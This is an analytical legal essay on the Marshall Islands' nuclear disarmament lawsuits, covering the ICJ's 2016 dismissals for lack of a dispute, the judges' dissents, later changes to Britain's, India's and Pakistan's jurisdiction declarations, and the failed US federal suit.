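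The second statement was much stronger. On 13 February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, the Marshall Islands said states with nuclear arsenals "are failing to fulfil their legal obligations" to negotiate. It said Article VI and customary law each required them to begin and conclude talks immediately. The Court found this inadequate too. Britain had not attended, the conference had a broader subject than negotiations, and the statement criticised all nuclear-armed states without saying what Britain had done wrong. Britain therefore had no need to reply, and the Court would not infer disagreement from its silence.

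The Marshall Islands also pointed to votes at the United Nations. In December 2013 the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for urgent compliance with disarmament obligations and an urgent start to negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention. The vote was 137 to 28, with 20 abstentions. The Marshall Islands voted for the resolution and Britain voted against it. The Court accepted that votes can sometimes be evidence of a dispute, especially when governments explain them. But a resolution may contain many proposals, and a vote against the whole text does not show what a government thinks of each one.

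British conduct did not help the claim either. Britain had declined to join some diplomatic initiatives and was replacing its nuclear weapons, while ministers told Parliament that this was consistent with the NPT. The Court agreed that conduct can help show opposing views. But the Marshall Islands had never complained specifically about British conduct, so the Court was not satisfied that Britain knew, or must have known, of an accusation against it.

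Finally, the Marshall Islands argued that its application gave Britain notice, and that the two governments had plainly disagreed in court. The Court answered that a dispute must exist before a case is filed, and that the case cannot create it. Statements made during the case may only confirm that the dispute exists or clarify its scope.

### Eight votes to eight

The Court gave all three judgments on 5 October 2016. Sixteen judges sat in each case, including Bedjaoui.

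| Case | No dispute existed | The case cannot proceed to the merits |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8 to 8, carried by the President's casting vote | 9 to 7 |
| India | 9 to 7 | 10 to 6 |
| Pakistan | 9 to 7 | 10 to 6 |

Two judges account for the differences in these figures. Yusuf found a dispute with Britain but not with India or Pakistan. Tomka found a dispute but thought the claims inadmissible for another reason, so he voted against the majority on the first question and with it on the second.

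The judges split eight to eight on Britain's objection, and the president, Ronny Abraham of France, cast the deciding vote to uphold it. Six of the eight judges who voted for the objection were nationals of states that the Marshall Islands had accused, and none of the eight who voted against it was. This pattern does not show that anyone voted on national lines, because judges do not represent their governments and the other two votes for the objection came from Japanese and Italian judges.

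The Court decided only that on 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands had no dispute with these three states that the Court could hear. It dismissed the cases without ruling on what Article VI requires, whether customary law imposes the same duty, or whether Britain or the other two states had complied with either. In a historical introduction, it quoted its 1996 statement about an obligation "to achieve a precise result", but neither reaffirmed nor qualified it.

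Britain's other objections also remain undecided. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* agrees that no dispute existed but says the Court should also have ruled on those objections and put less weight on awareness.

### The quarrel over awareness

Judges may publish opinions explaining why they disagree with a judgment or its reasoning. BASIC, a British security think tank, explains that these opinions have no legal weight of their own but may matter in future disputes. They deserve attention in the Marshall Islands cases because half the judges in the British case rejected the result.

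The dissenting judges' main complaint was that the Court had invented the awareness test. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford* notes that neither the Court nor its predecessor had ever rejected an entire case because there was no dispute when the applicant filed it. They had rejected part of a claim for that reason three times, each time after the applicant had set out its grievances to the other state and then added a new one in court. Belgium, for example, had complained to Senegal under the convention against torture but raised customary law only when it sued. Its earlier silence on customary law suggested that the two states did not disagree about it. The Marshall Islands and Britain had not exchanged letters setting out grievances before the case, so nobody could draw the same inference.

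The Court cited two precedents for the test, a 2011 judgment between Georgia and Russia and a later one between Nicaragua and Colombia. It delivered the later judgment on 17 March 2016, the day after the Marshall Islands hearings ended, so neither side could discuss it there. In that judgment, the Court noted that Colombia knew Nicaragua opposed its conduct at sea. Crawford read this as a remark about the facts, since the Court had not said that a dispute required such knowledge.

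Robinson (2016), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson*, examined each cited passage and reached the same conclusion. In the Georgian case, the Court had discussed whether Russia knew of certain documents partly because Russia denied being a party to the dispute. When the Court found a dispute between the two countries, it did not mention awareness. Robinson contrasted this with a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, where the Court expressly made knowledge a condition of complicity. He thought the majority had "confused the incidental with the essential".

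Yusuf found the test contradictory. The Court had said that notice was unnecessary, but he could not see how a government would become aware of a claim without some sort of notice. He also doubted that judges should investigate the mental processes of states, "provided they do possess such cerebral qualities".

This last objection is weaker than the first. Courts often decide what a company or government must have known from the letters it received and the people who read them, so a judge can find that a government "could not have been unaware" of something without looking into its mind. Robinson himself accepted that a court can examine a subjective fact objectively. The awareness requirement is a problem because earlier cases did not impose it.

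Some of the dissenters also thought Britain met the test. Robinson found it hard to believe that the Nayarit statement had escaped British attention. He assumed a copy would have reached the Foreign Office by the next day.

*Separate Opinion of Judge Sebutinde* cites better evidence. On 12 February 2014, the day before the statement, a British minister wrote to Jeremy Corbyn, then a backbench MP, explaining why Britain would not go to Nayarit. The government was concerned that efforts under the humanitarian initiative "appear increasingly aimed at pursuing a Nuclear Weapons Convention", and it preferred gradual disarmament through the NPT. Sebutinde concluded that Britain had stayed away because it expected to hear views opposed to its own.

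The letter shows that Britain knew of a disagreement over how to pursue disarmament. The Court required Britain to have known that the Marshall Islands was accusing it of breaking the law, and the letter does not quite show that. But it does make Britain's absence from the conference a poor reason for discounting the statement, since a government could otherwise avoid a dispute by staying away. Crawford noted that absence made little difference anyway. India and Pakistan both attended, and the Court was not satisfied that they were aware of a dispute either.

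The Court's more important reason was that the statement named no state and described no particular conduct. Sebutinde replied that everyone knows which nine states have nuclear weapons, so the Marshall Islands did not need to list them. She would require more precision from a state making a complaint in a purely bilateral setting.

Crawford cited a 1962 judgment on South Africa's rule over South West Africa, now Namibia, in support of a similar approach. The Court had held that states which have already debated a question collectively need not debate it again individually. In his view, the Marshall Islands had joined one side of a well-known disagreement over Article VI by the time of Nayarit. The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) had been making much the same complaint.

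This is a convincing account of how governments argue about disarmament. Small states in particular mostly make their arguments at conferences, often in groups. Still, the Marshall Islands could easily have written to London, and a respondent may reasonably want to know which of its policies a claimant considers illegal. The Marshall Islands also had a short record on disarmament. Tomka noted that it had not been particularly active on the issue at the United Nations, including in its voting up to 2012.

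### A defect the applicant could cure

The dissenters also objected to the Court's strictness about timing. Crawford relied on a principle that dates from the *Mavrommatis* case of 1924, which allows the Court to overlook a defect in an application if the applicant could cure it by filing again. In 2008 the Court applied this principle to a case that Croatia had brought against Serbia before Serbia became a member of the United Nations. The Court overlooked the defect because Serbia had joined by the time it ruled on jurisdiction.

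Compared with this, failing to complain clearly enough before suing looks minor. By October 2016 Britain knew that the Marshall Islands accused it of breaking Article VI. Robinson pointed out that the Marshall Islands could in theory bring a second case and that Britain could no longer plead ignorance. *Marshall Islands Judgments and Multilateral Disputes at the World Court* makes the same point. A second case would now be much harder, though, because Britain has changed its declaration.

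Bennouna (2016), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna*, called the judgment an "exercise in pure formalism" and voted against the majority in all three cases. Bedjaoui (2016), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Bedjaoui*, also complained of excessive formalism. He argued that nuclear disputes are special and that the Court could not properly decide Britain's objection at a preliminary stage.

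The majority's best argument is that, in fairness, a respondent should have a chance to answer a complaint or change its conduct before it has to defend itself in court. Robinson thought the Court could deal with any surprise through its rules of procedure. Those rules would give Britain time to prepare its defence, but not a chance to avoid the case by changing its policy or opening talks with the Marshall Islands.

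Early warning is risky for the claimant, however, because the respondent may withdraw its consent to the Court's jurisdiction before the claimant can file. As Tomka pointed out, some states have changed their optional clause declarations to keep a particular dispute out of court. The awareness test would be a modest burden if respondents had to keep their declarations in place for a few months after receiving a complaint. Without such a rule, a small state must make its accusation clear enough to create a dispute and then hope to file before the other government changes its declaration.

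### Three governments with different records

Yusuf rejected the awareness test in all three cases and criticised the Court for treating the respondents' positions as almost identical. He preferred to compare what each government had said and done about disarmament talks.

Britain had consistently opposed multilateral negotiations on nuclear disarmament. In August 2011 Prime Minister David Cameron rejected immediate negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention as the way to a world without such weapons. In November 2012, after voting against a resolution on multilateral disarmament talks, Britain said it saw "little value" in pursuing them outside the established forums. In July 2013 a minister told the House of Lords that Britain had not attended a UN working group on multilateral disarmament talks and did not intend to. In Yusuf's view, the Nayarit statement was a protest against this policy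 and began a dispute that became fully clear during the proceedings.

India had voted for all twenty resolutions that followed up the 1996 opinion. Since 1987 it had also co-sponsored an annual resolution calling for a convention against the use of nuclear weapons, and at Nayarit itself it asked for support for such a convention. *Declaration of Vice-President Yusuf* therefore concludes that India and the Marshall Islands agreed on the need to negotiate. Yusuf accepted that there was no dispute, and voted with the majority in both the Indian and Pakistani cases.

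This approach takes more account of the evidence than the majority's does, but it is generous to India. The Marshall Islands had complained about both India's growing arsenal and its attitude to talks. Yusuf focused on the talks because the Nayarit statement, the applicant's main evidence of a dispute, concerned negotiations. Yet, as Tomka recalled, India asserted in its written defence that the applicant's position "lacks any merit whatsoever", which suggests that it disagreed.

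If voting for negotiations is enough to show that no dispute exists, a government can avoid a lawsuit that way while building more warheads. Britain opposed negotiations more openly, which made it easier to sue under Yusuf's approach.

### Judging one nuclear power without the others

The Marshall Islands could have cured the defect that defeated its claim against Britain by sending a letter to London. In his opinion in the Indian case, Tomka accepted that a dispute existed but argued that the Court could not judge India's conduct in the absence of the other nuclear powers, a problem that a letter would not have solved.

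His argument starts from the interdependence of disarmament obligations. International law does not require any state to disarm alone. The NPT requires states to negotiate towards disarmament together, and any customary duty would probably be similar.

A judge therefore cannot assess one government's good faith in isolation. If India refused to discuss a limit on its warheads, it might have no interest in disarmament, or it might be responding sensibly to China's refusal to accept any limit. To tell which, the Court would have to understand China's position, and China had declined to appear. Tomka thought the Marshall Islands had itself recognised this problem by suing all nine states. Since six of them were absent, he considered the claim inadmissible.

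Tomka's reasoning resembles the Monetary Gold rule on absent states, but he said explicitly that he was not applying that rule, which is narrow. Crawford explained that it applies only when the court must make a finding about the absent state before it can decide the case. The rule does not apply merely because a judgment might imply something about that state, since judgments bind only the parties.

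Two of the cases that Crawford cited show when the Court will decide a claim that affects a state not before it. In 1995 the Court refused to decide Portugal's claim against Australia over a treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor. It would first have had to decide whether Indonesia's occupation of the territory was lawful, and Indonesia was not before the Court. In 1992 the Court allowed Nauru to sue Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had shared in administering the island. A finding against Australia might have embarrassed the other two, but the Court did not have to rule against them first.

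The claim against India is closer to Nauru's. The Court could find that India had negotiated in bad faith without first finding that China had done so. Tomka was concerned that the judges would lack the information to make a sound finding about India. His objection could therefore stop cases that the Monetary Gold rule would allow.

Crawford called the third-party objection perhaps the most plausible of Britain's remaining arguments. He accepted that nobody can negotiate alone and that the Court cannot order absent states to join talks. But he thought a state could still break a duty to negotiate through its own conduct, and that the Court could say so. Whether the absence of other states prevented such a ruling would depend on what Article VI requires and on the precise ground for finding a breach. The Court could settle neither without hearing the full case, so he would have deferred the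 objection to the merits stage.

The claims against Britain show why the precise ground matters. One was that Britain had failed to conclude negotiations. A court could hardly decide that without asking which other states had prevented an agreement, so Tomka's objection is very strong here, especially if Article VI imposes an obligation of result.

The complaint that Britain had obstructed talks is different because it concerns Britain's own choices to vote against negotiations and stay away from the UN working group. A judge could ask whether a state that must pursue negotiations may do these things, and most of the evidence would come from Britain's own statements. Britain might answer that talks without Russia or the United States were pointless. The judge would then have to consider those states' positions, but they explain their votes and policies in public, and Britain could present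 that evidence in its defence. Tomka's objection makes such a case harder but does not seem enough reason to refuse to hear it.

The absent governments also had a limited way to take part in the British case. When a dispute concerns a treaty, the Court notifies the treaty's other parties, which may then intervene to explain how they interpret it. The Court notified the NPT's parties, so China, France, Russia and the United States could have argued about the meaning of Article VI without becoming defendants. However, their interventions would not have covered their own conduct in negotiations, and they could not have intervened this way in the cases against India and Pakistan, where the claims rested on customary international law.

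Tomka's approach would also reward states that refuse the Court's jurisdiction. By refusing, China or Russia would protect itself and make it harder to sue Britain, which had accepted jurisdiction. Tomka regretted this result and called the present system "rather unsatisfactory". He traced the problem to the Court's origins in arbitration between pairs of states, and to the major powers' opposition to compulsory jurisdiction in 1920 and 1945. If the founders of the United Nations had given the Court jurisdiction over every member, the Marshall Islands could have brought all the nuclear powers before it together.

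## What changed after the 2016 judgments

The International Court of Justice has made it easier over the past fifteen years for a state to sue over a treaty breach that did it no particular harm. But Britain, India and Pakistan, the three states that the Marshall Islands managed to bring before the Court, have rewritten the terms on which they accept its jurisdiction. A new disarmament case against any of them would probably fail because the state had not consented to the Court hearing it.

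### Suing over a common interest

The change in standing began with a case about Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture, who was living in Senegal. Belgium sued Senegal in February 2009 for not putting him on trial, in the case that became the International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012). Belgium had asked for his extradition, which arguably gave it a special interest, but the International Court of Justice (2012) did not need to decide that. It held that Belgium could sue simply as a party to the convention against torture, because all the parties share an interest in seeing torturers brought to justice. Tomka recalls that Belgium helped Senegal comply with the judgment, partly with money, and that Habré received a life sentence in May 2016.

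The Gambia relied on this precedent when it sued Myanmar in November 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya. Myanmar replied that only a state affected by the alleged genocide could complain, and that the natural claimant was Bangladesh, which had taken in many of the refugees. But Bangladesh could not sue, because it had opted out of the Genocide Convention's compromissory clause.

The International Court of Justice (2022) rejected Myanmar's argument. It held that every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in preventing genocide, so any of them may sue, regardless of whether a more affected state can. The Court reasoned in part that the victims of genocide are often nationals of the accused state, so requiring claimants to show a special interest would often leave no state able to sue.

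Myanmar also objected that the real claimant was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 57 states that Myanmar said was paying all The Gambia's legal costs. The Court answered that a state may accept political and financial support, and that its motives for suing are irrelevant to jurisdiction. The ruling matters to small states, which can seldom afford years of litigation against a large one.

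Other governments soon used the same rule. Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria over torture in 2023, and South Africa sued Israel over Gaza later that year. In both cases the Court issued interim orders on the basis that any party to the treaty may complain. Nicaragua has accused Germany of facilitating genocide in Gaza by supporting Israel. According to the AFP report *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026), Germany told the judges in September 2026 that they had no jurisdiction.

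The Gambia's case has gone furthest, reaching a judgment on the merits although The Gambia suffered no direct injury and sued over a common interest. The International Court of Justice gave its final judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) on 19 November 2026, with eleven other states intervening. AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) calls it the first time the Court has condemned a state for genocide. The vote was nine to six, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment. Myanmar must investigate suspects, change its law and let displaced Rohingya return safely. It has two years to report on restitution and propose compensation.

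### A note and a month of silence

The Gambia also had to pass the awareness test that the Marshall Islands had failed. The Court kept the test but applied it more leniently.

The Gambia's evidence began with two speeches at the UN General Assembly. In September 2018 its president promised to champion "an accountability mechanism" for crimes against the Rohingya. A year later its vice-president said her government would lead efforts to take the issue to the Court. Neither speech mentioned the Genocide Convention. The Court held that a claimant need not name the treaty if the subject is clear enough, and it read the speeches together with two reports by UN investigators. In the later report, the investigators said Myanmar was responsible under the prohibition of genocide and welcomed The Gambia's efforts to bring a case.

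On 11 October 2019 The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note accusing it of violating the Genocide Convention. Myanmar did not reply, and The Gambia filed its case a month later. Myanmar then argued that a dispute requires "mutual awareness", meaning that Myanmar must have rejected the claim and The Gambia must have known that it had. The Court thought this unacceptable, because a government could then prevent a dispute by saying nothing. It inferred from the month of silence that Myanmar rejected the accusation, given how grave the charge was and how much Myanmar already knew.

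In 2016 the Court had refused to draw any conclusion from Britain's silence after the Marshall Islands' speech at Nayarit. That decision can be reconciled with the one in The Gambia's case, because The Gambia had accused one state by name and written to it directly. The Gambia could also cite investigators' reports, whereas no UN body publishes findings on which states are breaking Article VI. Still, a future claimant now has a fairly simple model to follow, which is to send a letter identifying the breach and wait a short time before filing.

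The Gambia could safely send its letter because Myanmar could not quickly withdraw from the Genocide Convention. Parties can leave only at the end of fixed five-year periods, and the period at the time did not end until January 2021. A state suing under the optional clause may not have this protection.

### Whether Article VI protects a common interest

The Court has never said whether Article VI is an obligation owed to all parties, and its method for identifying such obligations is unsettled. It looks for a common interest in the treaty's purpose, and sometimes also mentions the importance of the rights at stake or the risk that nobody else could sue. It has not said whether every duty in a treaty with such a purpose qualifies. Claus Kreß, whom Myanmar chose as a judge for the case, would have included only duties central to the treaty's common aim.

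Article VI seems to meet these tests. The NPT's preamble begins with the devastation that nuclear war would bring to all mankind. The duty is also hard to divide into separate promises to each state, because Britain cannot meet its duty to Ireland to negotiate disarmament in good faith while breaching the same duty to Mexico. A nuclear-weapon state that refuses to negotiate usually injures no state in particular. Even the Marshall Islands' injury came from nuclear tests rather than from a refusal to negotiate.

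Judge Xue Hanqin of China, who dissented on standing in 2022, warned that one could find the same kind of common interest in many other treaties, including those on disarmament. She was objecting to the majority's reasoning, but she described its implications fairly.

The best contrary argument comes from the Court's description of the Genocide Convention. In 1951, and again in 2022, the Court said that the parties to such a treaty have no interests of their own and no balance of advantages to maintain. The NPT, by contrast, is a bargain in which the non-nuclear states have their own interest in getting what they were promised. But this difference hardly helps a nuclear-weapon state, because a state that has kept its side of a bargain is the obvious one to complain when the other side does not deliver.

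Standing would be harder to establish against India or Pakistan, which are not parties to the NPT. Arms Control Law's *My thoughts on the customary status of Article VI of the NPT* (2014), a blog post on the Marshall Islands' applications, points out that a duty found only in the treaty is owed at best to the other parties, not to the whole international community. A claimant against a non-party would therefore have to show that a customary duty exists and that every state may enforce it.

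Standing would therefore probably not be the main obstacle to a claim against an NPT party, but standing does not give the Court jurisdiction. *Marshall Islands Judgments and Multilateral Disputes at the World Court* quotes a 2006 judgment in which the Court called the status of a rule and consent to jurisdiction "two different things". The Gambia had a compromissory clause that Myanmar had accepted in 1956. The NPT has no such clause, so a state complaining about Article VI still needs an optional clause declaration that covers its claim.

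### How the three respondents closed the door

Gilder (2021) argues in *The Uncertain Adjudicatory Future of Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the Marshall Islands cases worsened existing problems with Article VI. The respondents' changes to their declarations support his argument.

Britain made a new declaration on 22 February 2017, within five months of the judgment. The declaration, published by the International Court of Justice as *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), excludes any dispute connected with nuclear weapons or nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have also consented and are parties to the case. Another new exception requires a claimant to give six months' written notice of its claim and of its intention to go to court if the two sides cannot settle.

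The foreign office minister Alan Duncan explained the changes to Parliament the next day in a statement titled *International Court of Justice: Optional Clause Declaration*. He said they incorporated two of Britain's main arguments against the Marshall Islands. The government did not believe anyone could meaningfully judge British conduct on disarmament "in isolation". Britain had put that argument to the Court, which never ruled on it, and the rewritten declaration meant Britain no longer needed a ruling. Britain's position resembles Tomka's, though Tomka regretted the result.

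In practice, Britain's nuclear exception is close to absolute. BASIC's *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons* (2017) considers it highly unlikely that the other four NPT nuclear-weapon states will ever accept jurisdiction, and notes that the wording would cover even a British nuclear attack. Its conclusion that no nuclear case against Britain is possible goes too far, because the declaration governs only the optional clause. A state could still sue under a treaty with its own compromissory clause, such as the Genocide Convention, if the facts fell within that treaty.

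A smaller amendment makes it harder to revive the Marshall Islands' case. Britain already excluded repeated disputes, and in 2017 it added repeated claims, whether the same state or another brings them. The Court had found that no dispute existed in 2014, so the Marshall Islands could have argued that a second case would not repeat one, but it could not so easily deny having made a claim.

Britain also excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth. That rules out Australia and Kiribati, where Britain tested nuclear weapons. The common-interest rule might have let an unaffected state outside the Commonwealth sue instead, as The Gambia did when Bangladesh could not, but the nuclear exception now prevents that too.

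Pakistan replaced its declaration in March 2017 and excluded matters relating to its national security. India followed in September 2019. Its declaration, which the International Court of Justice (2019) publishes, does not mention nuclear weapons, but several of its exceptions could defeat a disarmament claim:

- Disputes connected with hostilities, self-defence and similar situations, including measures for "ensuring national defence". The reference to national defence is new, and India would surely say that it covers its nuclear arsenal.
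- Disputes about a multilateral treaty to which India does not belong, such as the NPT. If India does belong to the treaty, every other party must join the case, unless India agrees to jurisdiction.
- Disputes whose facts, causes or origins date from before the declaration. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could argue that almost any complaint about its weapons has older roots.

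The treaty exception is the least secure of these, because a claimant could rely on customary law instead, as the Marshall Islands did. The other two do not depend on the source of the obligation.

In August 2023, Canada changed its declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, Iran had sued Canada over state immunity, one day after depositing a declaration that covered little else. Canada responded with a rule against suits filed so soon after a declaration and copied Britain's notice requirement almost word for word, as Latvia had done in 2019. Penny counted 74 declarations in force in early 2026, just before Iceland added its own, and found that 58 of them contained at least one substantive exception. Britain was still the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration,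 and Penny doubts that Britain's declaration has any meaningful compulsory effect.

### The notice trap

Tomka opposed requiring claimants to give warning, because the respondent could immediately change its declaration before the claimant filed. When he wrote, a claimant could reduce this risk by giving only a short warning or no explicit one. Britain's declaration removes that option by requiring six months' warning before a suit, and it also reserves Britain's right to amend its exceptions "at any time".

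Costa Rica has its own declaration and has never belonged to the Commonwealth. If Britain had promised in a treaty to share vaccine technology, and Costa Rica believed that Britain had broken the promise, none of Britain's present exceptions for particular subjects would cover the claim.

| Date | What happens | Could the Court hear a case filed that day? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Costa Rica sends London written notice of its claim and its intention to sue | No, because the six months have only just begun |
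| 15 July 2027 | Talks stall, and Britain notifies the UN of a new exception for disputes about medical technology | No, because the six months are still running and Britain now excludes the subject |
| 1 September 2027 | The six months end | No, because the new exception is in force |

Costa Rica can never sue without Britain's acquiescence. If it files early, it has not given enough notice, and if it waits, Britain has until the end of August to replace its declaration, which takes only a short letter. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2017) reproduces the letter that Britain's ambassador sent in 2017, which replaced the previous declaration "with immediate effect".

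The Court's record suggests that it would honour even a change made so plainly to escape a case. In May 1994 Canada excluded disputes over its fisheries enforcement in part of the north-west Atlantic from the Court's jurisdiction, two days before a controversial law on the subject took effect. The following year Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas, and Spain sued. The Court upheld the exclusion, observing that states sometimes make such exceptions because they "feel vulnerable about the legality of their position". In 2016 it confirmed that a state may reserve the right to withdraw its declaration at once. Penny reports the suggestion that a "courageous Court" might still insist on reasonable notice, but thinks this a remote possibility.

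Britain and Canada both defend the notice period as a chance to negotiate, but their freedom to change their declarations during the talks weakens this argument. Penny points out that the accused state can negotiate without fearing that a judge will decide the matter if the talks fail. The main restraint is political, since a government that publicly blocks a particular lawsuit looks as if it expects to lose. Other states may also use the six-month period against it when it wants to sue them.

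A state can remedy this with a simple promise that changes to its declaration will take effect only after six months, as many states already do. If that period is at least as long as the notice a claimant must give, the claimant can file before the change applies. The United States had made such a promise when Nicaragua sued it in 1984.

### Ending consent and vetoing enforcement

Nicaragua filed its case on 9 April 1984, accusing the United States of arming the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Three days earlier, the United States had told the United Nations that its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction would no longer cover disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. But in that declaration, made in 1946, it had promised six months' notice of termination. The Court held the United States to that promise and accepted jurisdiction. Under the terms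 of Britain's current declaration, the American change would have taken effect before Nicaragua filed.

The United States stopped taking part in Nicaragua's case in January 1985. That October it gave notice to end its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction, which *Marshal Islands v The World* contrasts with its earlier promotion of the Court. The notice could not stop Nicaragua's case, because later changes do not affect a case already under way. It did protect the United States from future cases, so the Marshall Islands could not use the optional clause against it in 2014. A state can leave a treaty with a compromissory clause for the same purpose, as the United States later did with its 1955 treaty with Iran.

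In June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had illegally used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs, and that it owed compensation. The American declaration had an exception for multilateral treaties, so the Court could not apply the UN Charter and relied on customary law instead. India's treaty exception therefore offers it only partial protection.

Nicaragua then asked the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Under Article 94 of the Charter, the Council may recommend or order measures "if it deems necessary", so it can decline to act even without a veto. In October 1986 eleven of its fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance. Britain, France and Thailand abstained, and the United States vetoed it.

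The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on peaceful settlement. That rule does not mention decisions under Article 94, and the United States voted in its own case. The General Assembly called for compliance a few days later but could not compel it. Nicaragua withdrew its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government, and the Court never fixed an amount.

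A judgment on Article VI against any of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states could meet the same veto. Myanmar has no veto, but a single friendly permanent member could use one on its behalf. Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes that the judgment cannot be appealed. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the ruling a "great disappointment" the day after it was issued.

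## The Marshall Islands against the United States in American courts

On 24 April 2014, the day it filed its nine applications in The Hague, the Marshall Islands also sued the United States in a federal court in San Francisco, so it did not have to rely on the United States agreeing to appear in The Hague. Three years later an appeals court rejected the claim in an opinion that considers at length whether American judges can enforce Article VI.

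### Why an American court

In the Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Complaint for Breach of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), its lawyers reasoned that if a federal court could not hear the dispute, then on the American view no court could. They asked the judge to do three things:

- declare that Article VI obliges the United States to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and, in the ICJ's words of 1996, bring them to a conclusion;
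- declare that the United States was in continuing breach;
- order it to comply within one year, including by "calling for and convening" negotiations on nuclear disarmament in all its aspects.

The complaint did not seek money for the 67 nuclear tests on the islands. This helped with sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue a government without its consent, because a 1976 statute waives immunity for some claims that do not seek money. Davis (2016) points out in *The Nuclear Zero Lawsuits* that the American suit alleged only a breach of the treaty and left out the customary-law claims made in The Hague.

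The Marshall Islands admitted that it was novel for a foreign state to bring a treaty dispute to a US court. But it counted nineteen cases between 1789 and 1838 in which the Supreme Court had decided treaty claims or defences involving the US government. Those cases show that American judges will interpret a treaty against their own government, but not that a foreign state may ask them to do so. On the day the lawsuit was filed, Opinio Juris' *Marshall Islands Sues to Enforce Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* (2014) called it mostly "grandstanding" and said it was hard to imagine that the NPT was self-executing, as a treaty must be for American courts to apply it directly.

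### The 2015 dismissal

The government asked the court to dismiss the case without considering whether the United States had broken the treaty. Two days before the hearing in January 2015, Judge Jeffrey White of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent both sides a *Notice of Tentative Ruling and Questions*. In it, he asked the government what mechanism it thought ensured that states complied with the NPT. White gave his own answer on 3 February in his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, where he wrote that enforcement depends on "the interest and honor of the parties", a phrase the Supreme Court had used in 1884.

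White's first ground for dismissing the case was lack of standing. A claimant in a federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a judgment would probably redress. The Marshall Islands argued that the American breach exposed it to nuclear danger. White held that everyone shares this danger, so the injury was not particular to the Marshall Islands. At the ICJ, by contrast, a shared interest can be enough for standing.

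The second injury the Marshall Islands alleged was the loss of a bargain. In a brief quoted by Courthouse News, its lawyers argued that it had kept its own promises under the NPT but had not received the good-faith negotiations promised in return. White was willing to assume that a broken bargain could give a party standing. But he saw no useful order to make, because the other parties to the treaty were absent from the case and compelling one nation to perform would not cure the injury.

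This makes sense if Article VI is an obligation of result. It is less convincing if Article VI is an obligation of conduct, because a judge could in principle tell one state to make its own effort, and the other parties bargained partly for that effort. The Marshall Islands weakened its position here by asking for a declaration that the United States must bring negotiations to a conclusion.

White also held that the case raised a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. He relied on a 1993 decision in which the appeals court refused to enforce a statute requiring the Secretary of State to open talks with other countries about protecting sea turtles. He considered self-execution "irrelevant" when a party to the treaty was suing, but the appeals court focused mainly on it in its opinion.

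### Self-execution and the wording of Article VI

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, unanimously upheld the dismissal on 31 July 2017. Writing for the three judges in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States*, McKeown (2017) began with the apparent paradox that the US Constitution makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", yet American courts cannot enforce all of them.

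Her main authority was *Medellín v. Texas*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about Article 94 of the UN Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions. The Court read those words as a commitment by governments to act in future, not as an instruction to judges. So even a state that won a case against the United States at the ICJ could not simply ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

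McKeown found the same features in Article VI:

- "Undertakes to pursue negotiations" promises future action, and only the executive can negotiate with other countries.
- "A treaty on general and complete disarmament" brings in the Senate as well, because two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty.
- "Effective measures" has no definition, and what counts as effective is a matter for nuclear experts and negotiators.
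- "At an early date" looks to the future and gives a judge no deadline to apply.

She added that the NPT does not mention enforcement by national courts. The Warsaw Convention on international air travel, by contrast, specifies how and where claimants may sue airlines for damages.

McKeown's point about "effective measures" is hard to answer, but she made too much of "undertakes", which she called "meek" and at most hortatory, meaning that it encourages but does not command. Articles I, II and III of the NPT use the same verb for duties that nobody considers optional, such as accepting inspections. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the ICJ held that "undertake" in the Genocide Convention was not merely hortatory. Stronger wording also does not necessarily make a provision self-executing. McKeown herself cited an article of the Refugee Convention under which states "shall as far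 as possible" help refugees to settle, and the Supreme Court had found that article not to be self-executing.

McKeown's conclusion would hold even if the verb were stronger, because a treaty can give a strict duty to the President rather than to judges. Laurie Ashton, counsel for the Marshall Islands, argued at the hearing that the President already had the power to negotiate and needed no legislation, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit Hesitant to Get Into Nuclear Disarmament*. But in McKeown's view, a provision that depends on action by the President is no more self-executing than one that depends on a statute.

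### What the Senate heard in 1969

McKeown also looked for signs of what the Senate intended when it approved the NPT. J. William Fulbright, who chaired its foreign relations committee, had urged his colleagues to consent. When senators asked what would happen if the United States broke the treaty, he said that "nobody is going to be able to enforce the treaty against us". Senator John Tower asked whether the United States could still transfer nuclear weapons to an ally in a crisis. Fulbright answered that the United States would simply violate the treaty in that case, and agreed that this meant treating it as a scrap of paper.

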